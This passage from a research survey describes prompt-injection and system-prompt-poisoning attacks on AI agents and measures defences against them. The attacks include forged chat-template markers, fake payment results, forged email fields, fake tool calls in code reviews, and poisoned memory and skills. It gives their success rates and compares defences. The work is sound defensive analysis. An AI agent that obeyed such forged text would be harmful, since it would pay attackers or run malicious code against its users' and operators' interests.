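Testing a model with another model's markers also gives some idea of how much careful tokenizing would help, because those markers are usually ordinary text to the model being tested. Kimi-K2 and Llama 4 share no markers, yet on InjecAgent Kimi-K2 obeyed 40.4% of instructions wrapped in Llama 4's markers, compared with 15.6% of plain ones. Turning those markers into ordinary tokens couldn't have helped, because they were already ordinary tokens to Kimi-K2. GLM-4.5 obeyed 57.2% of instructions in its own markers but no more than 0.3% in any other model's, so tokenizing its own markers as ordinary text might have stopped most of the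 attack.

#### Filters and other defences

An application could delete any text that matches a known marker. To test whether an attacker could evade such a filter, Hwan Chang and colleagues randomly removed, replaced or inserted characters, changing about 10% of the template text. On the three models they tested, the altered markers still worked better than no markers.

But they didn't run the altered text through a filter. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a 12-character marker has about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of surviving intact. Some of the remaining effect may come from intact markers that a filter would have removed.

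Replacing the characters in the markers with look-alikes from other alphabets removed nearly all the benefit of including them. The attack's success rate on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for the plain instruction, and its rates on GPT-oss and Llama 4 also fell to about those of the plain instruction. An application could defend against the attack by making the same substitution in any tool output that resembles a marker.

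The team also tried five existing defences on Qwen3 and Grok-3. Three of them work through the prompt:

- a warning not to follow instructions in tool output, including any in chat-template format
- symbols that mark where tool output begins and ends
- a repeat of the user's request after the tool output

With any of these defences in place, forged markers still succeeded more often than the plain instruction did against an undefended agent. The defences therefore fell short, but this comparison doesn't measure how much they helped, because it changes both the attack and the defence.

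The remaining two defences are detectors, a classifier from ProtectAI and a commercial product called Lakera Guard. They scan tool output and discard all of it if they flag an injection. Both reduced the success of every version of the attack. Adding forged markers made the invented conversation less successful against these detectors, probably because they recognised the markers. But discarding the output also removes information the agent needs, so the agent completed fewer of its users' tasks.

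### Invented conversation history

An attacker can also forge the record of what the agent has already done. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), written for the security company Akamai, describes such an attack on Varda, a fictional AI travel agent. Varda's system prompt includes a rule against confirming a booking without a successful payment on record, and its booking tool requires a transaction number.

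The attacker first questions Varda to learn its rules, the names of its tools and what a payment result looks like. The attacker then tries to insert a fake payment result into the conversation, so that when Varda checks for a payment, it finds one and issues the ticket. Amit presents this as a worked scenario and gives no success rate.

The right defence depends partly on how the invented result gets into the conversation. If the attacker types it into the chat, it arrives inside a user message, and careful handling of markers may help. But some applications store the conversation in the user's browser and accept the full message list from it with each request. An attacker could then add a message with the tool role, and the chat template would put genuine markers around it.

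Amit recommends having the booking service check the transaction number against its own payment records. This check works however the false result arrived, because it doesn't rely on what the model sees in the conversation. In the shop, the refund tool could likewise look up each order itself.

### Agent data injection

Choi, Kim and colleagues study forged facts more broadly in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They divide what an agent reads into instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. In an email, for example, the sender's address is trusted because the mail service supplies it, while the body is untrusted. The attacker adds text A to the untrusted part. In an ordinary indirect injection, the model M responds almost as if A were one of its instructions:

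M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U).

In agent data injection, it responds almost as if A were trusted data:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U).

An attacker who can write to the system prompt gets M(I + A, T, U) even if the model never treats data as instructions.

Suppose a staff member tells the shop's agent to pay large refunds only when the manager has approved them by email. The attacker sends an email whose body contains text made to look like a second email, in which the manager approves a refund. The agent follows its instructions correctly and pays the attacker.

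The forged punctuation doesn't have to be exact. A mail tool may alter quotation marks in an email's body so that ordinary software won't confuse them with the ones that separate fields, but a language model may still read them as separators. Against GPT-5.2, altered quotation marks worked 41.8% of the time, and dollar signs in their place worked 38.8%.

Choi and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Success rates ranged from 31% to 43% on structured data such as emails and calendar entries, and from 33% to 100% on web pages. The web results are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they probably come from only 15 cases per model.

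#### Attacks on working products

The team also demonstrated the attack on three deployed web agents, including Claude in Chrome. A fake product review reused the number the agent had assigned to the page's "Buy Now" button. When the agent tried to load more reviews, it bought the product instead. ChatGPT Atlas resisted this attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict.

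Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were vulnerable to a GitHub comment with a forged author line. When asked to apply the project maintainer's fix, they proposed the attacker's command. Another attack put a fake tool call and its result in the description of a proposed code change. The fake result showed harmless code, so the agents treated the review as finished and moved to merge the real, malicious code.

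By default, these coding agents ask for approval before running a command, but the explanation they show the user is based on the forged facts, so the command looks reasonable.

The fake tool call resembles ChatInject because it copies the text that separates tool calls from their results. In Codex, that text is only line breaks, so a filter has no distinctive marker to remove, and it can't delete every line break from a document.

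#### Why existing defences miss it

On an adapted version of AgentDojo, 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded against GPT-5.2, compared with only 0.2% of 935 ordinary injected instructions. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter trained to detect hostile instructions, flagged none of the data injections, which contain no such instructions.

Adding random tags to field names cut the attacks' success rate to 28.7%. The agent completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks with the tags, compared with 86.5% without them. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as transactions it had to total. The strictest version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks.

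OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that the companies had confirmed the attack was valid but hadn't informed his team of any fix. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

### Whether forgery counts as system prompt injection

Text that a model mistakes for a system message counts as system prompt injection, but only as a borderline case. Invented history and agent data injection don't count, because they falsify the facts the agent applies its instructions to, without changing the instructions. Varda's payment rule, for example, stays in force throughout the attack.

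It is less clear whether ChatInject succeeds by borrowing the system's authority. Its forged system message contains only an order to ignore earlier instructions or, in the conversation version, a statement that the user has made an additional request. The attacker's command is in a forged user message. A user's instructions already outrank tool output, so the attack could work even if the model gave the forged text only the user's authority.

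Ye and colleagues' tests on gpt-oss-20b give another reason to doubt that forged system messages work. When they placed a correctly marked system prompt 100 tokens into scrambled conversations, their probe gave it a score of only about 5% as system text. Unmarked text at the very beginning scored close to 100%. If other models work the same way, a system message forged in an email comes too late in the context for the model to recognize it as one. A change to the start of the real system prompt has both the early position and the right markers.

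Researchers could test whether a model gives forged system messages more authority than forged user messages by forging the same text as each type and comparing how often the agent follows it. The text would have to contradict the user's real request. If the agent followed the system version more often, the model would be giving it more authority. *ChatInject* doesn't include this comparison.

Even when an agent treats a forged message as coming from the operator, its effect usually lasts only for the session, as with other indirect injections, unless the agent saves the forged rule to its memory file.

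## Defences and what each one stops

A common defence against prompt injection is a filter that scans user messages and tool outputs. It doesn't scan the text that the shop's own software puts in the prompt, so it misses the refund sentence if that sentence is in the shop's stored template. The customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the order lookup returns an ordinary record, and both pass the filter. A filter might catch a forged system message, or the email that plants a false note in the agent's memory, because those come from outside.

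Adding helpful text to the user's message also fails, but because the hostile text outranks it. In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Zongze Li, Guo and Cai tested three such additions besides the Explicit Reminder defence: two correct examples, two examples with correct reasoning, and a request to think step by step. Gemini-2.5-flash's score stayed very low in every case. They argue that the request to think step by step reinforced the attack, because the model had only the attacker's faulty reasoning to copy. But under the two example-based poisons, the model scored 1.8% and 2.4% with the request and 2.4% and 1.8% without it, so the request seems to have made no difference.

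### Before the text loads

The simplest protection is to let fewer people and programs change the prompt. The account that saves the shop's chat messages doesn't need write access to the table of prompts. Removing that access would close the route that CodeWall described at McKinsey. Requiring a colleague to approve each edit would probably have caught the February change to Grok. The May change got around xAI's review, so a written rule isn't enough. The server should reject any prompt that has no recorded approval. A change log shows who edited the prompt and when, provided the same person can't also edit the log, but it doesn't prevent the edit.

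#### What a signature proves

A checksum is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a prompt. Changing one character of the prompt changes the fingerprint. The shop can record the fingerprint when the manager approves the prompt, then recompute it and compare the two each time it loads the prompt. But if the shop keeps the recorded fingerprint in the same database as the prompt, an intruder can replace both.

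A digital signature avoids this. The manager signs the fingerprint with a private key SK, which the shop stores elsewhere, to get σ = Sign(SK, H(p)). The software that later reads a prompt p′ from the database uses the matching public key PK and

loads p′ only if Verify(PK, H(p′), σ) is true.

The public key can check signatures but can't make them, so control of the database no longer lets an intruder install a new prompt.

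If the intruder adds the refund sentence after the manager has signed, the prompt's fingerprint no longer matches the signed one, so the software rejects the prompt and can fall back on the last approved copy. *Governable AI* (2025) demonstrates this on Linux with signed rule files for a safety module. When the researchers altered a file, the operating system refused to load it and logged the attempt.

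Signing does not help if the owner copies a ready-made prompt that already contains the injected sentence, skims it and signs it, because the signature will be valid on every load. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested this case with knowledge packs (bundles of reference text) on a Raspberry Pi 5, where checking a pack took about 4.5 milliseconds. Both of the study's verifiers accepted a poisoned pack that carried the publisher's current signature. The model answered all 30 test questions correctly before receiving the pack and none afterwards. The study concludes that someone has to establish whether the content can be trusted before signing it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) also says that signatures on tools address provenance but not intent.

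The manager signed only the template, but the model also reads the agent's memory, which the software appends at run time. If an email has planted a note about a new payment processor in that memory, the check on the template still passes. Having the software sign the assembled prompt wouldn't help, because it would sign the note too.

An altered chat template adds its text even later, after the shop's check has finished. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only a model's weights or program files. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent that paper's attack by construction, but open model hubs rarely do this, according to the paper. This defence also requires an honest signer, because a volunteer who has altered the template in a GGUF file can sign that file too.

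Li, Guo and Cai recommend signatures or checksums for system prompts but didn't test them. They suggest checking before an application is deployed, which would miss an edit to a live database, so the check has to run every time the application loads the prompt.

Other proposals attach the check to each piece of the prompt. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) signs a segment's content C together with metadata M that records its type, source and trust rating. The signature is σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M)), where ‖ means concatenation. Relabelling an email as the operator's text would then invalidate the signature. *A2AS* (2025) attaches a hash to each message and lets the developer reject or log a mismatch. These labels might help against forged system messages, but verifying a label doesn't ensure that the model treats the text accordingly.

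#### Signing an agent's memories

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tested signatures on memory entries in 15 company scenarios. A server uses a secret key to tag each entry the agent writes. Entries that an intruder puts straight into the database have no valid tag, so the agent ignores them. This cut the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero. But an ordinary user can persuade the agent to write a hostile entry, which then gets a valid tag. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) reports the same weakness when an attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write to memory.

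Sharma's second layer deals with these validly tagged entries. The system finds the 20 entries that best match a question, draws five at random and answers from those. It does this five times, another model judges the answers, and the majority verdict decides which answer the user gets. If one of the 20 entries is hostile, each draw includes it with probability 5/20, or 25%. Even if it corrupts every answer it touches, it has to appear in at least three of the five draws, and the chance of that is

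10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

The measured rate was 8.0%. With only 11 entries to draw from, the limit rose to 41.5% and the measured rate was 37.8%. In a separate test, the attacker's queries led the agent to write the hostile entries itself, and the full defence reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

Answering every question five times takes a lot of compute. Sharma reports that utility on harmless queries was 90% with signatures alone and 85% with both layers. The random draws also work only if the agent searches its memory. OpenClaw loads all of MEMORY.md, so a hostile line in that file would be present for all five answers.

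#### Fixing the approved version

Version pinning, unlike a publisher's signature, stops a rug pull, in which a publisher turns hostile and changes a tool description the user has already approved. The client program keeps a fingerprint of each approved description and refuses the tool if the server later sends a different one. However, *MCP-38* (2026) reports that current clients for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) do not alert users when a tool's definition changes, and *MCPGuard* (2025) found no mandatory version signing, change auditing or checks on where updates come from.

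According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), the add-on tool MCP-Scan checks that trusted tools still match their pinned versions and validates lists of permitted tools. *ETDI* (2025) instead proposes changing the protocol by tying tool definitions to OAuth, a standard for granting access, and adding policies on what each tool may do.

Pinning doesn't protect against a description that was already hostile when the user approved it, which is the case *MCPTox* measured. A pinned skill can also fetch text that isn't pinned. The money-radar skill, for example, fetched its paid links from the publisher's server. Pinning also delays legitimate updates, including security fixes, until somebody reads and approves them.

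#### Review by a second model

Li, Guo and Cai also suggest having a separate, trusted model check each prompt's examples for false answers and faulty reasoning before use. They didn't test this either. Such a model might well catch bad arithmetic, but it couldn't tell whether the account in a refund rule belongs to the shop unless the shop gave it a list of accounts. With that list, an ordinary program could do the comparison.

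The closest measurements come from skill scanners. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, compared several on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills:

| Method | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default settings | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| The same scanner with a small language model | 68 of 80 (85%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
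| The researchers' system, reading the skill's content only | 54 of 80 (68%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| The researchers' system, with pattern matches and sandbox records | 68 of 80 (85%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |

To produce the sandbox records, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tries out each skill for up to five minutes in an isolated environment. It skips dangerous actions but records that the skill called for them. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave the system these records and the skill's content, without the pattern matches, it caught 63 malicious skills and flagged only five benign ones. The records accounted for most of the improvement, so watching a skill run was much more informative than reading it. The same approach would be harder with the shop's prompt, which does nothing unusual until somebody asks for a refund.

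Even an 8% false alarm rate is a burden when malicious skills are rare. If 2% of 10,000 skills were malicious, roughly the share that *ClawdPwned* reported, then at these rates the full system would flag 170 malicious skills and about 817 harmless ones. About five out of six alarms would be false. Cisco's default settings would flag 182 malicious skills and 5,390 harmless ones.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (Yue Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results from those of Truong-Le and colleagues. On 839 malicious and 545 benign skills, Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious ones and flagged 1.1% of the benign ones. SkillSpector caught none, and SkillFortify caught 25.3% but flagged 49.9% of the benign skills. Different test settings probably explain much of the gap for Cisco's scanner. Yue Wang and colleagues gave it only each skill's main instruction text and counted only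 high or critical alerts, whereas Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert on the whole package.

Yue Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. On skills from sources outside its training data, it caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. It flagged only 9.4% of benign skills from the same sources as its training data, so it had apparently learned to treat unfamiliar writing as malicious.

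Both collections mix malware with hostile instructions, so neither shows how well a scanner finds skills that attack only through their text. Determined attackers also evade scanners more often than these figures suggest. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that scanners used at installation largely fail against attackers who adapt to them, while a tool that monitored skills as they ran caught 97% of attacks with 2% false alarms.

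### While the agent runs

#### Remembering a claim without obeying it

An agent can remember a stranger's claim without treating it as an instruction. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) first planted a note in OpenClaw's memory that called for a short risk review in every document. The agent added the review in 14 of 30 office tasks whose instructions never mentioned it. That number fell to zero when the user told the agent not to add the review, and to four when a memory note discouraged unrequested additions. But both remedies require the owner to foresee the unwanted behavior.

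ZoneClaw divides memory into a policy zone that only the user writes, a trusted zone, and an untrusted zone for claims from outside, each stored with its source. It divides the agent into four roles. The Observer reads outside material and records claims in the untrusted zone, but can't act on anything. The Planner and the Executor do the user's work and never read the untrusted zone. The Gatekeeper can move a claim into the trusted zone if it agrees with the policy or with what the trusted zone already contains.

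In the shop, the email about a new payment processor would go into the untrusted zone, and the part of the agent that pays refunds wouldn't read it. A genuine email about a new processor might also stay there until the owner confirmed the change.

Ma and colleagues tested four attacks, such as a note that adds a hidden recipient to outgoing emails. In 480 trials with four models, the defence cut successful attacks from 372 to 6, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458. Attackers who knew about the defence failed in all 30 trials. The prototype enforces the separation by giving each role its own context and list of tools. It doesn't use the operating system's access controls, so the results don't show whether it would stop a script that writes to the files directly. The defence also doesn't help if the attacker can edit the policy zone.

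#### Write protection and approval

Zijun Wang and colleagues added an instruction to AGENTS.md telling the agent to get approval before changing its files. This blocked nearly all legitimate changes along with the hostile ones. An instruction also protects a file only while the model follows it. In HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, a script altered HEARTBEAT.md without the model choosing to edit it.

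The operating system can enforce the rule instead. If the agent runs under its own user account and has read-only access to identity files owned by the owner's account, neither the model nor a script it starts can change them. The agent then can't refine its persona or its profile of the owner, and some users would miss that. MEMORY.md can't be read-only, because the agent needs to write to it.

To protect memory, the software can show the owner each proposed note with its source and save it only if the owner agrees. The shop owner would probably question a refund account that came from a stranger's email. But this defence needs someone to be present, and MemGhost worked best in background runs with nobody present. People also stop reading the notes if the agent asks for approval too often.

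*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* proposes four permission levels to limit how often the assistant asks for approval. The assistant would read project files silently, log its changes to them, ask before running commands or using the network, and have no access to passwords. But CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are often project files, so an assistant could rewrite its own standing instructions and leave only a log entry. To prevent this, changes to instruction files would also have to require approval.

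#### Fewer permissions

These measures all try to keep hostile text from gaining authority. Permission limits reduce what the text can do if those measures fail. In the earlier comparison of break-ins, an intruder who controlled an agent gained the actions in P \ W, which are those the agent can take and the intruder otherwise can't. Taking away the agent's permission for an action removes it from P, and so from what the intruder gains.

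Suppose the shop's refund tool accepts only an order number and looks up the card that paid for the order. The hostile sentence can name any account, but the tool has no field for one. None of the 100 refunds in the earlier example would be diverted, even if the model followed the sentence every time. The drawback is that customers whose cards have expired would need help from a member of staff. A daily limit on refunds would be weaker but wouldn't affect these customers.

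*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes two systems of this kind for OpenClaw. NemoClaw runs the agent in a sandbox and lets it connect only to listed network addresses, which should block connections to an attacker's unlisted server. IronClaw isolates untrusted tools, limits what each may do and keeps credentials outside the agent. The same paper notes that most OpenClaw defences only partly protect the agent's instructions and judgment. For example, an agent can give slanted advice with no permission beyond the ability to reply.

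### Models that question the operator

Li, Guo and Cai's most ambitious suggestion is a model that detects the contradiction when the system prompt requires wrong answers and the user asks for a right one, then refuses to answer and alerts the developer. They offer this as a direction for research and report no test.

Honest system prompts often conflict with what users ask for. A car dealer's bot won't sell a car for a dollar, and a shop's bot won't refund a kettle after 30 days. If the shop has 200 refund conversations a day and one in 20 includes a request that the policy forbids, a model that flags these conflicts would raise ten false alarms a day. It would also refuse a teacher who wants flawed solutions for a class to correct.

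Customers could also exploit the feature by inventing a conflict with the agent's rules to make it stop. If the model settled conflicts in the customer's favour, it would become vulnerable again to the user-side attacks that hierarchy training was meant to prevent. A careful system prompt injection might also never trigger an alarm. For example, if the injected prompt sends refunds through a new "processor", a customer who asks for a refund without saying where to send it doesn't contradict the prompt.

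A milder version seems more promising. The model would still follow the operator but record each conflict in a log that the prompt can't switch off. Ten conflicts a day would mean little, but a jump to 80 the morning after an edit would give the shop a reason to read the edit. The model could refuse only instructions that plainly harm the user, much as Claude is already meant to do under Anthropic's constitution. That would leave legitimate operators mostly undisturbed, though it again depends on the model recognising the harm.

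### After hostile text gets in

Publishing the prompt lets outsiders look for bad edits. Users found the February 2025 change to Grok's prompt because Grok revealed its instructions to them, three months before xAI published the prompt. But in the July episode, the public copy didn't match the text the model received. A company could prevent this by generating the published copy from the live prompt after everything else has been added. Publication also helps attackers imitate the operator's wording, and it would reveal any fraud checks in the shop's prompt. Few people would read a kettle shop's prompt, so publication works best for products with many curious users.

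An operator can also put fixed questions to the live agent every hour and compare the answers with approved ones. Li, Guo and Cai's plain instruction, which made nearly all of Gemini-2.5-flash's answers wrong, would show up within a few questions. A conditional attack is harder to catch. If hostile text affects a share q of requests, and the operator draws n test questions from similar requests, the chance that at least one is affected is

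1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If an attack affects one request in 50, 20 test questions have a 33% chance of triggering it at least once, and 100 have an 87% chance. Testing valuable actions works better than adding questions. The shop could place a dummy order every morning, ask for a refund and check where the money goes.

The test has to use the same software and prompt that customers use, because an attacker may change only the public version, as happened with Amazon Q. A test can't reveal text that appears only after a secret trigger phrase, unless one of its questions happens to contain the phrase.

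Once someone notices a problem, the operator can restore an earlier prompt in minutes. An agent's memory is harder to restore, because a planted note may have been there for weeks and the latest backup may contain it. Deng and colleagues propose that the agent return to regular snapshots of validated memory, protected by cryptographic fingerprints, but they don't measure how well this works. If logs recorded when the agent saved each note and where it came from, the owner could delete one note without losing the rest. Restoring files doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid, and a scheduled task like the one in Zenity Labs' attack would soon overwrite the clean copy.

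### Defences against each route

Deng and colleagues also chart which defences work against which threats. In their chart, execution controls don't count as a defence against memory poisoning because they don't keep the false note out of the agent's memory. In the table below, a defence "reduces" an attack if it makes the attack less likely to succeed or limits the damage. "Stops" applies only to text the defence covers and assumes the attacker can't switch the defence off or steal its keys. Both ratings are based on a measurement, a documented case or the way the defence works. "Untested" means the defence might help, but none of the studies described above measured it.

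| Defence | Edit to the stored prompt | Third-party prompt, file, skill or tool description, hostile when approved | The same, changed after approval | Altered chat template | Memory and identity files | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on user messages and tool output | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | Untested | Reduces |
| Edit rights and review | Reduces | Untested | Does not reach | Untested | Does not reach | Does not reach |
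| Signatures and checksums | Stops | Does not reach | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Untested |
| Version pinning | Does not reach | Does not reach | Stops | Reduces | Does not reach | Does not reach |
| Scanning before loading | Untested | Reduces | Untested | Untested | Untested | Does not reach |
| Lower trust for outside text | Does not reach | Untested | Untested | Does not reach | Reduces | Untested |
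| Write protection | Reduces | Does not reach | Reduces | Does not reach | Reduces | Does not reach |
| User approval of memory changes | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | Reduces | Does not reach |
| Permission limits | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Flagging contradictions | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
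| Published prompts | Reduces | Untested | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach |
| Fixed-question tests | Untested | Reduces | Untested | Untested | Untested | Does not reach |
| Logs and restoring a known version | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Untested | Does not reach |

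## How much public research there is and why it is limited

Many defences in the table are marked "untested" because few researchers have put hostile text into a system prompt and then tested defences against it. In May 2025, Guo and Cai wrote that they knew of no systematic study of attacks on system prompts. At least two related papers already existed. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) hid conditional instructions in the prompts of customized models, and *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) inserted hostile text into the system prompts of agents with tools.

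The table below lists the main studies that tested hostile standing instructions or imitations of them, whatever the researchers called them. It omits incident reports and security companies' demonstrations. "Own installation" means the researchers ran the real software on their own machines.

| Study | Year | Route of entry | Models | Agent with tools | Live product | Repeated by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
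| *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* | 2024 | Ready-made prompt | Customized models, for example for sorting text | No | Custom GPTs named as a potential target | None known |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2024 | Prompt from a dishonest supplier | 13 | Yes, simulated | No | None known |
| Guo and Cai | 2025 | System prompt, with access assumed | 4 | No | No | Similar result through chat templates |
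| Chang and colleagues | 2025 | Custom assistant's hidden instructions | ChatGPT | No | Yes | None known |
| *Your AI, My Shell* | 2025 | Rules files | Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cursor's automatic choice | Yes | Cursor and Copilot, own installation | Pillar had demonstrated the attack earlier |
| *MCPTox* | 2025 | Tool descriptions | 20 model settings | Only the choice of tool call | No | In part, by *MCPXKIT* |
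| *PARASITE* | 2026 | Ready-made prompt | 8, plus other sizes of Qwen2.5 | No | No | None known |
| Fogel and colleagues | 2026 | Chat template | 18 | Yes | Open-source agents, own installation | *BadTemplate* uses the same mechanism |
| *Trojan's Whisper* | 2026 | Start-up guidance in skills | 6 | Yes | OpenClaw, own installation | None known |
| *Your Agent, Their Asset* | 2026 | Memory, identity files and skills | 4 | Yes | OpenClaw, own installation | In part, by the MemGhost study |
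| *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (MemGhost) | 2026 | Memory, through an email | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main tests | Yes | OpenClaw and other agents, own installation | In part, by *Your Agent, Their Asset* |
| *ChatInject* | 2026 | Forged messages | 9 | Yes, simulated | No | Related finding in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* |
| *Confused ChatGPT* | 2026 | Third-party app given the developer role | 6 | Yes | Yes | None known |

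### The missing experiment

None of these 13 studies edits the stored prompt of a service a company runs for its customers. An intruder who gets into the shop's prompt panel could do this, so any estimate of the damage has to combine results from other attack routes. The four studies that gave the model no tools all put hostile text in an ordinary prompt, but they measured only what the model wrote.

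In the closest study, Hanrong Zhang and colleagues built ten simulated agents for settings such as finance and online shopping, with more than 400 tools among them. (Hanrong Zhang, of Zhejiang University, is not the Zhang who led the MemGhost study.) In their attack on the system prompt, which they call a Plan-of-Thought backdoor, the attacker might pose as a prompt engineer for hire and supply a prompt containing a hidden instruction. The instruction is meant to make the agent include the attacker's tool in its plan when the user's request contains a trigger, and behave normally otherwise.

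This attacker needs more access than the shop's attacker. They must write the system prompt, get the trigger into the user's request, and add a malicious tool to the agent's toolkit, whereas the shop's attacker writes one sentence and relies on a refund tool that is already there. The paper's abstract reports an average success rate of 84.30%, but this is the highest average in a benchmark covering many kinds of attack, so it shouldn't be taken as the rate for the system prompt attack.

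Nobody seems to have repeated any of these experiments exactly, but some findings agree across injection routes. Guo and Cai's instruction to give wrong answers sharply lowered newer models' mathematics scores, and a similar instruction in Fogel and colleagues' altered templates sharply lowered factual accuracy. The two memory studies come closest to a replication. In both, GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw usually acted on false notes already in memory, but the cases in the MemGhost study were selected for this effect, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

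### Few studies, or many names

Pham and Le call ready-made prompts an "underexplored surface". They say earlier research mostly covers jailbreaks, which act through the user's input, and backdoors planted during training. The neighbouring field of prompt injection is much larger. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 78 papers, whereas the inventory above has 13 entries, several of which concern files or memory rather than the system prompt itself.

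But researchers don't always find each other's work. *PARASITE* appeared more than a year after Guo and Cai's paper and doesn't cite it, and its review of related work mentions neither of the two papers from 2024.

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) lists the earliest paper, on the instruction backdoor, under training-phase attacks, in a group defined by changes to the training data. But the attack doesn't change the training data. According to the survey's own summary, the attacker embeds instructions in the application's prompt. A reader who checked the chapter on attacks against running models would find jailbreaking and prompt injection, but not this paper.

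New names for these attacks keep appearing. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses "prompt-induced backdoor" for hostile instructions and examples mixed into a normal system prompt. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for language-model applications, lists *PARASITE* in its database as a "conditional prompt hijack". Other terms include "guidance injection", "tool poisoning" and "memory contamination", so a search for "system prompt" will miss much of the relevant work.

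Different names can also hide different assumptions. The 2026 paper on style triggers assumes that neither the users nor the people deploying the application can see the system prompt. That would fit an application bought from a dishonest supplier, but not the shop, whose owner wrote the prompt and could read it at any time.

Some of the apparent scarcity therefore comes from work being published under other names. All five studies in the table on rules files, tool descriptions, skills and memory date from 2025 or 2026, and there are others. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) tested attacks through planning, memory and tools in four kinds of agent and found that attacks through memory lasted longest. Surveys have also begun to treat the system prompt as a subject. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) organizes its 42 pages around threats from system prompts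 and user prompts. But searching under all these names still finds no test of an edited prompt in a company's running service.

### Benchmarks that trust the system prompt

One proposed reason for the gap is that the common agent benchmarks, including the two best known, assume an honest system prompt. *InjecAgent* (2024) covers only indirect injection, as its title indicates. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases, which put hostile text in places such as emails and files. Hanrong Zhang and colleagues criticized both benchmarks for covering only indirect injection.

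Later papers often write the assumption into their threat models, the statements of what an attacker can do. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence, is a clear example. Let A be the agent, I the system instruction, u the user's request, C the material the agent has read, and δ the attacker's text. The paper considers two attacks:

A(I, u + δ, C), with C empty, for direct injection, and

A(I, u, C + δ) for indirect injection.

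System prompt injection would be A(I + δ, u, C). *AgentVisor* excludes it by assuming that the attacker can't modify I.

*AgentVisor* relies on the system instruction being trustworthy, because it defines an unauthorized action as one that departs from what the system instruction and the user intended. If an attacker has written part of the system instruction, a refund to the attacker's account may comply with it. To score that attack correctly, the benchmark would need a separate record of what the operator wanted, such as a list of permitted accounts.

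Other papers assume an attacker who knows a lot about the system but cannot edit the system prompt. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) lets the attacker see the model's parameters and the exact system prompt, but not change the prompt. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the attacker knows the prompt templates but controls neither the system prompt nor the user's input. *On Task, Off Track* (October 2026) still assumes the attacker cannot edit the system prompt, grouping the system instructions with the user's legitimate request and putting hostile text only in the untrusted content.

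Researchers can drop the assumption without building a new benchmark. Fogel and colleagues used two existing ones, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, for 3,868 agent runs in which they delivered a hidden instruction through the chat template. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), the attacker can't alter the deployed agent software, but the tests include contaminated memory and poisoned skills. These tests start with the hostile text already in place, so they measure whether the agent obeys it, not how it got there.

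The documents support the claim about benchmarks well, but the idea that these benchmarks have discouraged work on system prompts is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a team that adopts a ready-made test usually adopts its assumptions about the attacker too. AgentDojo remains popular. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on all four of AgentDojo's task collections.

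### Private prompts, missing reports and permission

Most operators keep their prompts private. This makes realistic tests harder, but it can't explain why there are so few tests of any kind. Guo and Cai didn't need a company's prompt for their tests. Pham and Le were able to examine the wording of some commercial agents' prompts, and xAI has published Grok's since May 2025. Privacy probably matters more for research on detection, because the surrounding text affects whether a reviewer notices a hostile sentence. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared how reviewers performed on real and invented prompts.

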